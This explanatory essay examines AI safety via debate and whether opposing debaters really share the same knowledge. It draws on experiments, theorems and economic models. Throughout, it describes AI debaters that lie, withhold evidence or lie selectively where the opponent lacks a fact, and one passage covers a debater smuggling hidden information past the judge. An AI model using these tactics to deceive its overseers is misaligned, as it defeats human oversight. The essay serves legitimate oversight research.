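# The assumption that opposing AI debaters share identical knowledge

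## What the honesty argument assumes about the two debaters

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle it alone, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which system won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, which means giving a system accurate feedback during training when the people providing that feedback have less skill or time than the task demands.

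Debate is attractive because the judge does not need to match the debaters' expertise. If one debater lies, the other gains by exposing the lie, and the judge needs less knowledge to follow that explanation than to find the answer. But the other debater must know enough to expose the lie. Researchers have usually assumed that it does because both debaters are copies of one model, so each knows whatever the other knows. How much of this is true depends on what "knows" means.

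### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question, *q*.
2. Each debater states an answer, *a*₀ or *a*₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

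The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to reward whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". Irving and colleagues considered making the game friendlier by rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly. They saw that, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, two debaters could collude on a consistent set of lies.

The model is trained through self-play, debating itself or its own earlier versions, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. The debates are there to supply the training signal. Once the model has learned to win them, it should open with the true answer, so its users can stop the game after step 2.

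In the paper's running example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement changes which answer looks better to the judge, and the exchange ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

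The honesty argument rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy for a debater trying to win. They treat the claim as empirical, so it may hold in one setting and fail in another. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on by changing only its own).

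The argument also explains why debates can be short. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one branch. That branch is evidence about the whole tree only because a strong opponent chose where to attack. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) that a debater's win supports its answer only on the assumption that the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms.

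### What it takes to refute a lie

Suppose the passport will be late, no expedited service exists, and Bob tells the judge that the traveller's papers are in order. For Bob to lose the debate because of this lie, Alice has to notice that the statement is false and give a reason against it, such as the passport office's letter. The judge then has to be able to check that reason, here by reading the letter and trusting that it is genuine.

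The judge only does the checking. Alice has to notice the lie and produce the reason, and she can't reliably do either if she has never learned of the delay. She might be suspicious anyway, but that would give the judge nothing to check. The delay is then a private fact that only Bob can use in the debate.

A mathematical example from the 2018 paper shows how little the judge has to do compared with the debaters. Alice claims that there are a certain number of primes up to some huge number, and she also states the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge only does some addition along the way and tests the last number for primality, but Bob must know at every halving which half contains the error. If he had to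 guess, and Alice put her whole error into one half each time, he would choose correctly with probability 1/2 at each step and reach the false entry after *n* steps with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For twenty halvings that is about one in a million, so Alice's false total would almost certainly go undetected, even though the judge's task is no harder.

The more elaborate rules that Barnes described to Filan depend on the same knowledge. A judge listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation deserves attention. So the rules let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which claim the debate examines next. An honest debater, meaning one who argues for the true answer with claims it believes, regains those points when the debate reaches the opponent's mistake. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and finds no mistake. The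 incentive works because, as Barnes put it, the debaters know which mistake is real, and without that knowledge an honest debater would be giving up points to examine claims it only guessed were wrong.

Some arguments are so complex that neither debater can find the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one of the main obstacles to debate. It is a separate problem from differences in knowledge, because it can arise even when both debaters know the same things.

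### Four meanings of identical knowledge

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, states the assumption explicitly. Because the honest and dishonest debaters are copies of each other, "they know everything the ...". The argument relies on this for cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The honest debater must be able to predict the answers, or at least know how likely each one is. Human debaters are not copies, so for experiments with people the group proposed good-faith communication between the two sides, so that each would come close to knowing what the other knew and would not be continually surprised.

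The phrase covers at least four conditions, each of which can hold without the ones after it:

- The debaters have shared weights, meaning that both run on the same trained parameters.
- They have the same context. A model's context is everything it has received or produced in the current session: instructions, documents, history, tool results and its own reasoning.
- They bring the same facts to bear within a given effort, for instance after the same amount of reasoning.
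- All of this is common knowledge. Each debater knows what the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Suppose the debaters in the vacation example are two copies of one model, but only the copy arguing for Bali can read the traveller's mailbox. A letter there from last week says that the passport will be late. The copies have identical weights, but neither learned about the letter in training, because the passport office wrote it after training ended. The copy arguing for Bali can therefore claim that the passport is ready, and the other copy won't have the information to refute it.

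Giving both copies the same mailbox does not guarantee that they can use the same facts. If it holds three thousand messages and each copy can read only a few hundred before it must speak, one may open the letter while the other reads hotel receipts. Even if both find the letter, the copy arguing for Bali may not realise that its opponent has found it, and so may risk the lie and get caught. The judge comes to no harm in that case, but the honesty argument was supposed to deter lies as well as catch them, and a debater is deterred only if it expects to be exposed.

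So shared weights guarantee only the first condition, and nothing about the session the two copies are in. They are still useful because both copies start with the same training, general knowledge and skill at argument, and each is a good model of how the other tends to respond.

The distinction matters because debaters in experiments commonly share the same weights. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which reports early experiments with the language model Claude 2, one model received two different prompts and produced two separately sampled arguments, each written without seeing the other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a single model plays both roles under different prompts, and each player's reasoning is hidden from the other player and the judge. In both designs, the debaters share all their weights but not their full context, since a player's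 own reasoning is part of its context.

### What the 2018 paper says about matched debaters

Irving and colleagues saw that debate needs evenly matched sides. If Alice is too strong, they wrote, she may be able to "lie in ways that Bob cannot refute". They thought this was easy to fix, because self-play lets both debaters use the same weights, and they spent the rest of that discussion on the advantage of speaking first or second. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also describes debate as training a model to win against a copy of itself, and Barnes told Filan that one would probably want two copies of the same model.

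Using a copy of the model as the opponent is a good remedy for differences in strength, because the copy is as capable as the original. But a weaker debater can refute a stronger one if it has the right document, and an equally strong debater can fail without it. This difference in access doesn't appear in the formal game, because the first step gives both debaters the question and any material that comes with it. In one of the paper's examples, the question "Should we interview Eve?" comes with a résumé and links to her past work, so the rules give both debaters the same documents.

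A footnote in the paper notes that a model's limited capacity can make a perfect-information game behave like an imperfect-information one. In a perfect-information game such as chess, every player can see the whole position, while in an imperfect-information game such as poker, some of it is hidden. Debate is like chess in that both sides see the question and every statement so far. In terms of the four conditions, however, two debaters can see the same material and still differ in what they learn from it. This effect of limited capacity is one of the paper's two reasons for referring to Nash equilibria rather than simply optimal play. The paper returns to the point later and suggests letting each debater read the other's internal activations.

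The paper's remark about a coin flip concerns what the judge can verify. Some questions come with more material than a human can read, so the debaters reveal small parts of it, and Irving and colleagues insist that whatever they reveal must be impossible to fake. Debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Even if both debaters watched it land, and so have identical knowledge, the honest one cannot win because it has no evidence whose authenticity the judge can confirm. If only the liar watched, the honest debater does not even know which claim to dispute.

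The paper then lists ten reasons to worry about debate, from biased judges to unstable training, but does not include the possibility that only one debater has access to a fact.

### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, explains that the test gave the debaters knowledge, instead of abilities, that the judge lacked.

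Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was a small neural network, trained beforehand to recognise digits from four or six random non-black pixels and then held fixed. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, four or six in total, and the judge then favoured whichever claimed digit better fitted the revealed pixels. The debaters could choose pixels to mislead the judge, but they could not lie about what a pixel showed.

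The players chose their moves with a search procedure instead of a neural network. The search simulated 10,000 continuations per move and queried the judge directly, as a stand-in for debaters that had learned to play almost perfectly. When both sides had to declare their digits in advance, the researchers ran the game with each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any one of them succeeded.

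| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's win rate, liar free to change its claim | Honest player's win rate, both digits declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the debaters declared their digits, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. When the liar could change its story during the game, about half of the improvement disappeared with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. Much of the advantage of honesty therefore came from making the liar commit to one claim.

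The experiment does not test the assumption of shared knowledge because it was run with that assumption in place. Both players saw the whole image in every version. They also had the same search budget and the same access to the judge, and each planned as if its opponent had all this too. The results therefore show how often the honest player wins when it already has every fact that could refute the lie, but not how quickly that rate would fall if it couldn't see part of the image.

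Even though both players had complete knowledge, the liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games. Its wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 easily passing for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules were responsible. An honest player could disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the game allowed players to show only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not show the judge a refuting fact that it knew.

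Researchers have since moved on to text debates between large language models. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes two sets of findings from 2024 as the first empirical evidence that such debates help a judge recognise the truth. In one, researchers at Anthropic gave two models excerpts from a science fiction story and withheld the text from the judge. This kept the arrangement of the MNIST game, with a passage in place of the picture. Both debaters read the same text, so the knowledge gap lay between them and the judge. When the debaters were trained to be persuasive, a language model acting as judge answered 76% of the questions correctly, against 54% without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) takes up a harder use, examining whether a critic's argument helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers for training.

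## How a fact known to one side lets a lie stand

Irving and colleagues also proposed an image game in which one debater's silence counts as evidence. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which animal it shows. The debaters argue in ordinary language and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Anything they say may be false, but each can reveal one pixel per debate, and that pixel is always genuine.

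Suppose Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog and can't admit this, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it and wins.

Usually neither debater has to reveal a pixel. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could win by showing that pixel, so not showing it is "an admission that Alice is telling the truth". Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. In OpenAI's announcement, they add that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar.

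### What a debater's silence is evidence of

Bob's silence about Alice's claim is an admission only if he could see the pixel she describes. Suppose someone covers part of his copy of the photograph and Alice makes a claim about a pixel in that part. Bob can't tell whether she is lying, so he may keep his own pixel either way, and the judge learns nothing from his silence.

Bob could still reveal the covered pixel on the chance that Alice is lying, but he can only do this once. If she makes ten claims about covered pixels and one is false, he has a 1/10 chance of picking the false one, and after a wrong guess he can no longer threaten to reveal a pixel. He might also catch the lie from the parts of the picture he can see, as Alice did with the blade of grass. When the private fact is a letter in a mailbox that only one debater can open, the other may have neither option.

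Other versions of debate rely on the same inference. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tested in 2019, if a debate ended with no disputed objections, the judge was told to assume that the remaining claims had no obvious flaw. The judge could also accept as true any claim that both debaters agreed on. The group was fairly sure that the first instruction was wrong, but because of the debaters' incentives rather than a difference in what they knew. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, so whether it objects depends on how the debate is going as well as on whether the claim is true.

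Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found signs that human judges trust a claim more when an opponent fails to refute it, even without being told to. Their debaters argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters quoted less new text per round than advisers (362 characters against 402), yet judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and only 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need less evidence because an opponent's failure to refute a claim makes it more credible.

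*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol that states the rule formally. Debater A reports a long computation step by step, and debater B can stop it at any step it believes is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. If B never objects, the judge accepts A's final output without checking any of it. This is reasonable because both debaters can query the same oracle, a source of answers that stands for human judgement, search results or sensor readings. Debaters who each see only part of the relevant facts need a different analysis, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists as a possible extension of its formal model.

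### How often the opponent must know

A small model shows how much the opponent has to know before lying stops paying. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. A debater can either tell a convenient lie or argue honestly, and four probabilities decide which is better:

- *k* is the probability that the opponent knows the fact that would refute the lie.
- *v* is the probability that a refutation succeeds if the opponent knows the fact.
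- *s* is the probability that the judge accepts a claim that nobody has refuted.
- *h* is the probability that the debater wins by arguing honestly instead.

The opponent refutes the lie with probability *kv*. The lie therefore survives with probability 1 − *kv* and wins with probability *s*(1 − *kv*). Lying stops paying when this falls below *h*, which happens once

*k* > (1 − *h*/*s*)/*v*.

Suppose *s* and *v* are both 0.9 and *h* is 0.5, its value when both sides have equally good honest answers. The threshold is then (1 − 0.5/0.9)/0.9, or about 0.49, so the opponent has to know the relevant fact about half the time.

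The judge has a different problem, which is how far to trust a claim that nobody has refuted. Suppose the claim is true with prior probability *p* and the debater asserts it whether or not it is true. A true claim always survives in this model, and a false one survives with probability 1 − *kv*. By Bayes' rule, a surviving claim is true with probability

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *kv*)).

The table uses the same values of *s* and *v*, with *p* = 0.5.

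| Probability that the opponent knows the fact (*k*) | Probability that a lie wins | Probability that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When the opponent never knows the fact, the judge ends at its starting probability of 0.50. The danger is greatest for a judge that wrongly assumes the debaters know the same things. If the opponent knows the fact only half the time, such a judge will be 91% confident in claims that are true 65% of the time.

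The threshold also depends heavily on the other numbers. It falls to about 0.12 if honest arguments win 80% of the time. Only the product of *k* and *v* matters, so lying is still the better strategy if the opponent always knows the fact but convinces the judge less than 44% of the time.

The model assumes that the judge never accepts a refutation of a true claim. Real judges sometimes do, and Michael and colleagues saw dishonest debaters persuade judges that their honest opponents had lied. If opponents could persuade the judge to reject one true claim in five, the probability that a surviving claim is true at *k* = 0.5 would fall from 0.65 to 0.59. The model also assumes that one claim decides the debate, that an opponent who knows the fact always uses it, and that the judge treats a failed refutation the same as no refutation.

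The most doubtful assumption is that the liar knows only how often its opponent is informed, and can't tell when. Suppose *k* is 0.8, well above the threshold. A debater that lies every time wins only about 25% of its debates. But a debater that can tell which facts its opponent lacks can lie only about those and argue honestly otherwise. It then wins 90% of the debates in which it lies and 58% overall, compared with 50% for a debater that is always honest. Self-play would presumably reward this strategy if the debater's context gave it enough clues, for example by showing that only it had received the mailbox.

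### A false claim that nobody can refute

In the version of the vacation debate where only Bob can read the mailbox, he tells the judge that the passport arrived on Tuesday. Alice asks for proof, Bob replies that the traveller has already put it in a drawer, and the judge chooses Bali.

Consultancy is the extreme case because there is no opponent to refute the adviser. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI are often in the position of a judge in consultancy, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But comparing consultancy with debate doesn't isolate the effect of a missing fact, because an opponent also contributes arguments and draws the judge's attention to weak points.

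An informed opponent doesn't help either if it has no chance to reply. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge decided after the opening statements, which each debater wrote without seeing the other's. Both debaters had read the story, but neither had been able to answer the other's claims.

### True evidence with the rest held back

A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. Suppose Bob has forty guest reviews of a hotel in Bali, and thirty of them complain about construction noise. He quotes three enthusiastic ones, and the judge confirms that the quotations are genuine. Alice hasn't seen the reviews, so she can only suggest that there may be worse ones. To contest Bob's case, she needs to show the judge the complaints, and she can't find them by checking his quotations more carefully.

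Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. This was the most common problem in those cases. All the quotations were verified, so the advisers misled judges partly by choosing what to leave out. An opponent who has read the same text can supply the missing passage, but may not. In 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had the story but failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Each percentage is based on only about 25 errors.

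A rerun of the 2018 pixel experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, measured the effect of selection more directly. The judge saw only 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the cells were always genuine. It was trained on random cells and then frozen. When a lone adviser chose cells to exploit this judge, the adviser's claimed answers became less accurate as it searched harder, with declines between 3.1% and 22.8% across six versions of the image sets. Adding an opponent who saw the whole image kept accuracy roughly flat.

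When the experimenters instead trained the judge on cells chosen by the players, debate worked only about as well as consultancy. A judge can therefore learn to account for selective evidence without an opponent's help, at least when it can train on many images whose correct labels are known. Far fewer such examples are available for questions that nobody can settle independently.

Some selection is possible even when both debaters know everything relevant. Holland and colleagues analyse a debater that shifts its reports slightly, within the error the protocol allows, to convey information about something the judge was not asked to decide. These shifts don't change who wins, but the information they convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent can look up the same facts and still has no violation to report. The verdict stays correct, so the harm is in what else the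 judge comes to believe.

### A true fact that the judge does not believe

Now suppose Alice is the one who can read the mailbox. She truthfully tells the judge that the passport will be late. Bob has never seen the letter, but he replies that the passport office is working normally and that there is no delay. The judge can't open the mailbox, so he has to choose between two confident statements.

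Bob would have said the same if Alice had invented the letter, so his denial is no more informative than silence. A judge who assumes that both debaters know the facts will treat the denial as informative anyway. Barnes and colleagues told their judges that exactly one debater was trying to make true claims. A judge following that instruction here would conclude that somebody was lying about the letter, and might decide that it was Alice, even though Bob is only guessing.

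Judges may distrust honest advisers whose claims they can't confirm, though the evidence is indirect. In experiments by Michael and colleagues with GPT-4 as the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The researchers think that a judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie can be sure of the answer, while an honest adviser never gives such a clear signal, so some doubt remains. GPT-4 was also poor at finding useful quotations and had no opponent to deny its claims, so the result shows only that an honest account can fail to convince.

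Alice can win if she can show the judge the letter in a form the judge trusts. If she can't, a debater in her place would learn from repeated losses to leave such facts out, and the judge would never hear about the delay.

Making the judge more sceptical deters more lies but also causes the judge to reject more true claims. In the model above, lowering *s* from 0.9 to 0.6 means that lying stops being worthwhile once the opponent knows the fact about 19% of the time, instead of 49%. But the judge then accepts only 60% of the true claims that nobody refutes, instead of 90%. Any rule for claims that only one debater can check involves this trade-off.

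## What has been proved about shared and private information

The model above uses invented probabilities for how often the opponent knows a fact. Researchers have proved theorems about debate, most of which assume both debaters start with the same facts. Each proof has a step that depends on what a debater knows, so we can remove a fact and check whether the step still works.

### Revealing every relevant feature

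In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey treat the world as a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A world is drawn at random, and both debaters see all of it. They debate the value of some function *f* of the features. Each debater names an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge knows each world's prior probability, updates on the revealed features, and then estimates *f*. A debater's score is the distance from that estimate to the opponent's answer, minus the distance to its own.

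Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal debaters give the true answer whenever *f* depends on at most *N* features, where *N* is the number of turns each debater has. Either debater can reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. The judge's estimate then equals the true value, and no other answer can beat it.

An example with two features shows how this fails. Suppose the trip to Bali is possible only if the passport arrives in time and the flights are running, so *f* is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. The flights are running but the passport is late, so the true answer is 0. The judge initially gives the passport a 90% chance of arriving in time. Bob has to argue for 1 and Alice for 0, and each has two turns.

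If both debaters can see both features, Alice reveals the late passport, the judge's estimate drops to 0 and she wins. If only Bob can see the passport, Alice can reveal only the flights, and Bob spends his turns on irrelevant features. The estimate then ends at 0.9, which is 0.1 from Bob's answer and 0.9 from Alice's, so Bob wins by 0.8 without lying. More turns would not help Alice.

The failure depends on Bob having to argue for 1. Suppose instead that both debaters choose their answers, and Alice chooses 1 because passports usually arrive. Bob then does best by answering 0 and revealing the delay, which earns him the maximum score of 1, so his private fact helps the correct answer win. Experimenters often assign the sides, as Irving and colleagues did with the handwritten digits, and a debater then can't switch when it learns that its side is wrong.

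Kovařík and Carey do not analyse such partly informed debaters. They also exclude false claims about features, reasoning that the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can then test it, but this reasoning doesn't cover features the opponent can't see.

In their model of independent evidence, each argument multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, and a single missing argument can reverse the judge's conclusion. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each debater can show two arguments. The first debater's arguments multiply the odds in its favor by 9 and by 3, and the second debater's arguments divide them by 3 each. The final odds are 27 to 9, or a 75% probability that the first debater is right, which is the correct answer if there is no other evidence. If the first debater doesn't know its stronger argument and has nothing to replace it, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%.

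A private fact can also let a debater win by stalling. In one of the paper's constructions, a debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. If both debaters know the solution, the opponent loses one turn revealing it. If only the debater who raised the problem knows the solution, the problem goes unanswered.

Shared knowledge isn't enough for the theorem either. If *f* depends on *N* + 1 features, even two fully informed debaters can leave the judge with the worst possible answer.

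### Knowing which arguments the opponent has

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) compares debaters who know each other's available arguments with debaters who know only their own. The judge first announces a rule that sets each side's chance of winning for every possible pair of arguments. The facts determine which arguments each debater has. Each then submits one argument, at the same time as the other. The error is the probability that the wrong side wins.

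In the main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. Each economist submits four precedents. The politician checks all eight submissions, and an economist who submits one that doesn't support their side loses immediately.

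Both economists can find four precedents, so finding four doesn't show the politician which economist is better supported. But one can choose from 35,960 different sets of four and the other from only 70, so the politician can identify the better-supported economist with a rule that rewards having more sets to choose from.

If each economist knows what the other has, the rule works as follows.

1. The politician goes through every possible set of four for each economist and highlights it with a probability of about 0.45%.
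2. For every pair of highlighted sets, one for each economist, a coin flip settles in advance which would win.
3. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted. If neither economist submits a highlighted set, each wins with probability 1/2.

The better-supported economist has, on average, about 162 highlighted sets to choose from. The other averages 0.3 and has none about 73% of the time. When the weaker side does have one, each of the stronger side's sets has an even chance of beating it, so the stronger side almost certainly has a winning reply. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the error is at most 0.0035%. Calculating the expression in their proof directly gives a smaller figure, about 0.00002%.

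The better-supported economist can pick the winning reply only if they know which highlighted sets the opponent has, because a set that beats one of them may lose to another. When the economists lack this knowledge, Heckett and Conitzer use a simpler rule. The politician ranks all the possible submissions of both economists in one random order, and the higher-ranked submission wins. Each economist then submits their highest-ranked available set, whatever sets the opponent has.

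The wrong economist wins only if the highest-ranked of the 36,030 available sets is one of their 70, which has a probability of 70/36,030, or about 0.19%. This agrees with Heckett and Conitzer's general theorem, which limits the probability of error to the losing side's share of all available arguments, averaged over the possible situations. The 0.19% is still small, but it is about 55 times the bound for economists who know each other's precedents.

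The error is this low because sets of four magnify a modest difference in evidence. The table applies the ranking rule to other cases.

| Precedents for each side | Precedents each side cites | Sets available to each side | Probability that the wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 8 | 1 | 32 and 8 | 20% |
| 32 and 8 | 4 | 35,960 and 70 | 0.19% |
| 28 and 12 | 4 | 20,475 and 495 | 2.4% |
| 24 and 16 | 4 | 10,626 and 1,820 | 14.6% |

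A cleverer rule for private information might do better in the minimum-wage example, but not in every debate. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which the deserving side has *m* arguments, the other side has *n*, and no rule can reduce the error below *n*/(2*m*). With common knowledge, the lowest achievable error falls faster than any fixed power of *n*/*m* as the deserving side's advantage grows.

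Giving the deserving side more arguments can raise the lowest achievable error, but only when the debaters don't know each other's arguments. The proof uses rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the side that should lose has one randomly chosen move and the deserving side has only the move that beats it. If the judge applies the usual rules, the deserving side always wins by playing its only move.

If the deserving side instead has all three moves, it can still make the winning move but no longer knows which one that is, because it could infer the opponent's move only when it had a single move itself. Under the usual rules it now wins only half the time. No rule can bring the error below 1/6, and the random ranking keeps it to at most 1/4. A debater with a large file of arguments may likewise do worse than one with a single relevant document, if the document also shows what the opponent will say.

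The debaters in all these games can choose what to submit, but they cannot lie. In the vacation debate, Bob could leave out the letter about the passport but could not say that the passport had arrived. The results therefore apply to selective evidence and not to lies. The low error rates also require the deserving side to have more arguments than the other, and a true answer sometimes has fewer than a false one.

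### Experts who observe the same state

Before AI debate existed, economists asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from experts who want different decisions. The answer depends on whether the experts observed the same facts and whether the decision-maker can verify their reports.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models parties whose reports the decision-maker can verify, so they can withhold facts but not invent them. In its model of competition, all the parties know the relevant facts. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, even a decision-maker who takes every report at face value reaches the right decision, because whenever a missing fact would change the decision, some party gains by revealing it. Kovařík and Carey's proof has the same structure, and both proofs fail if the party who would gain from revealing a fact doesn't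 know it.

In Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), the two parties have separate and imperfect information. Their reports are again verifiable, but a silent party may be hiding something or may simply not know, so full revelation fails. The arbitrator therefore places a heavier burden of proof on the party more likely to be informed. Shin shows that hearing both parties is better than relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even when the arbitrator is as well informed on average as each party. An adversarial procedure can therefore be useful even when the parties have private information, but the arbitrator has to know how well informed each side is likely to be.

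In other models, experts can say anything and the decision-maker cannot verify it. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), two experts observe the same state exactly and speak in turn. Consulting both helps if their biases point in opposite directions, and a round of rebuttal can lead to full revelation. In Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), both experts also observe the same state exactly. Battaglini obtains full revelation when the decision has several dimensions by having the decision-maker rely on each expert only where their interests match, but a debater rewarded only for winning has no such shared interest.

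In these models, two honest experts always agree because both observe the state exactly, so any disagreement proves that somebody is lying. If each observes the state with some error, honest experts will disagree too. Battaglini added such noise in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004) and found that full revelation is never possible. The loss can still become very small if the experts' observations become more precise or the decision-maker consults many experts. Adding experts helps because their errors average out, but a debate between only two systems cannot use this effect.

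### Moves hidden from the opponent

Complexity theorists classify debates by how much each player sees of the other's messages. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) distinguishes three cases. In a complete-information debate, both players see every message. In a partial-information debate, one player can send some messages that only the judge sees. In a zero-information debate, the opponent sees none of that player's messages.

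*Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) describes an earlier result that a judge with a small, fixed amount of memory can settle more problems by listening to debates in which a player can hide moves from its opponent than it can alone. Debates with complete information give the judge no such advantage. A player who can't see the opponent's moves can't adapt its story to them. However, both players still know the question, and the hidden information is a move chosen during the debate.

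*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows what can go wrong when only one player knows the facts behind a report. Its protocol extends work by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz. A prover argues that an input has some property, and a refuter argues that it does not. They settle this by simulating a machine that reads the input through several moving pointers. The judge has too little memory to follow all the pointers, so the prover reports what each one reads while the judge secretly follows one, chosen at random.

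If the prover misreports a pointer that the judge isn't following, the simulation no longer matches the real computation and may run forever. The refuter has seen the input and every earlier move, so it notices the false report and concedes the round. The judge then restarts with a newly chosen pointer. With four pointers, the judge has a more than 1/8 chance of catching a false report in each round, so after 35 rounds the chance of having missed every one is below 1%.

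Gezer then asks whether the same method would work if the refuter's choices were hidden from the prover. Those choices can move the pointers, so only the refuter would know what the pointers should read. It would have to report or check the readings itself, but it "cannot be relied upon to expose its own false reports". A round therefore can't be ended on the basis of false readings, although some other basis might work. The same difficulty arises in the vacation example, where only one debater can read the mailbox and nobody else can tell when he misreports it.

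### Unequal computing power with equal access

Three later protocols let the debaters differ in computing power or reduce what the honest debater has to work out. All three still give both debaters the same question and the same access to human judgement.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wanted a protocol in which honest debaters need only a realistic amount of computation. In a simple version of their protocol, as in the one that Holland and colleagues analyse, the opponent disputes one step of a long computation and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In slides about this work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the 2018 proposal as one in which both debaters "understand the full tree of relevant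 information".

Here too, the debaters and the judge consult the same oracle for both human judgement and outside facts such as search results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in practice, a debater consults human judgement by using its training to predict what a person would answer. Two copies of a model can make the same prediction about whether a sentence is misleading, but they cannot predict what last week's letter said. For facts like that, the proof needs both debaters to have actual access to the mailbox.

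The paper's example of a literature review shows where this matters. One debater searches for studies on caffeine and learning, decides which to exclude as flawed, and estimates the probability that a human rater would agree with each decision. If the other debater disputes an exclusion with an estimate of 3/4, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if about three quarters of them agree. But if the search returned a study only to the first debater, who never mentions it, the second debater has no decision to dispute.

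A debater that proposes its own solution must state it openly, so the opponent can examine it. This differs from proofs that convince a judge while keeping the solution secret. The paper leaves open what happens when debaters have only approximately correct access to human judgement, although real models have no better access than that.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses arguments that both debaters know contain a flaw neither can find. For example, two AI systems can establish that a huge number is not prime without being able to find its factors. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim for each range that it contains no factor, and the opponent cannot say which claim is false.

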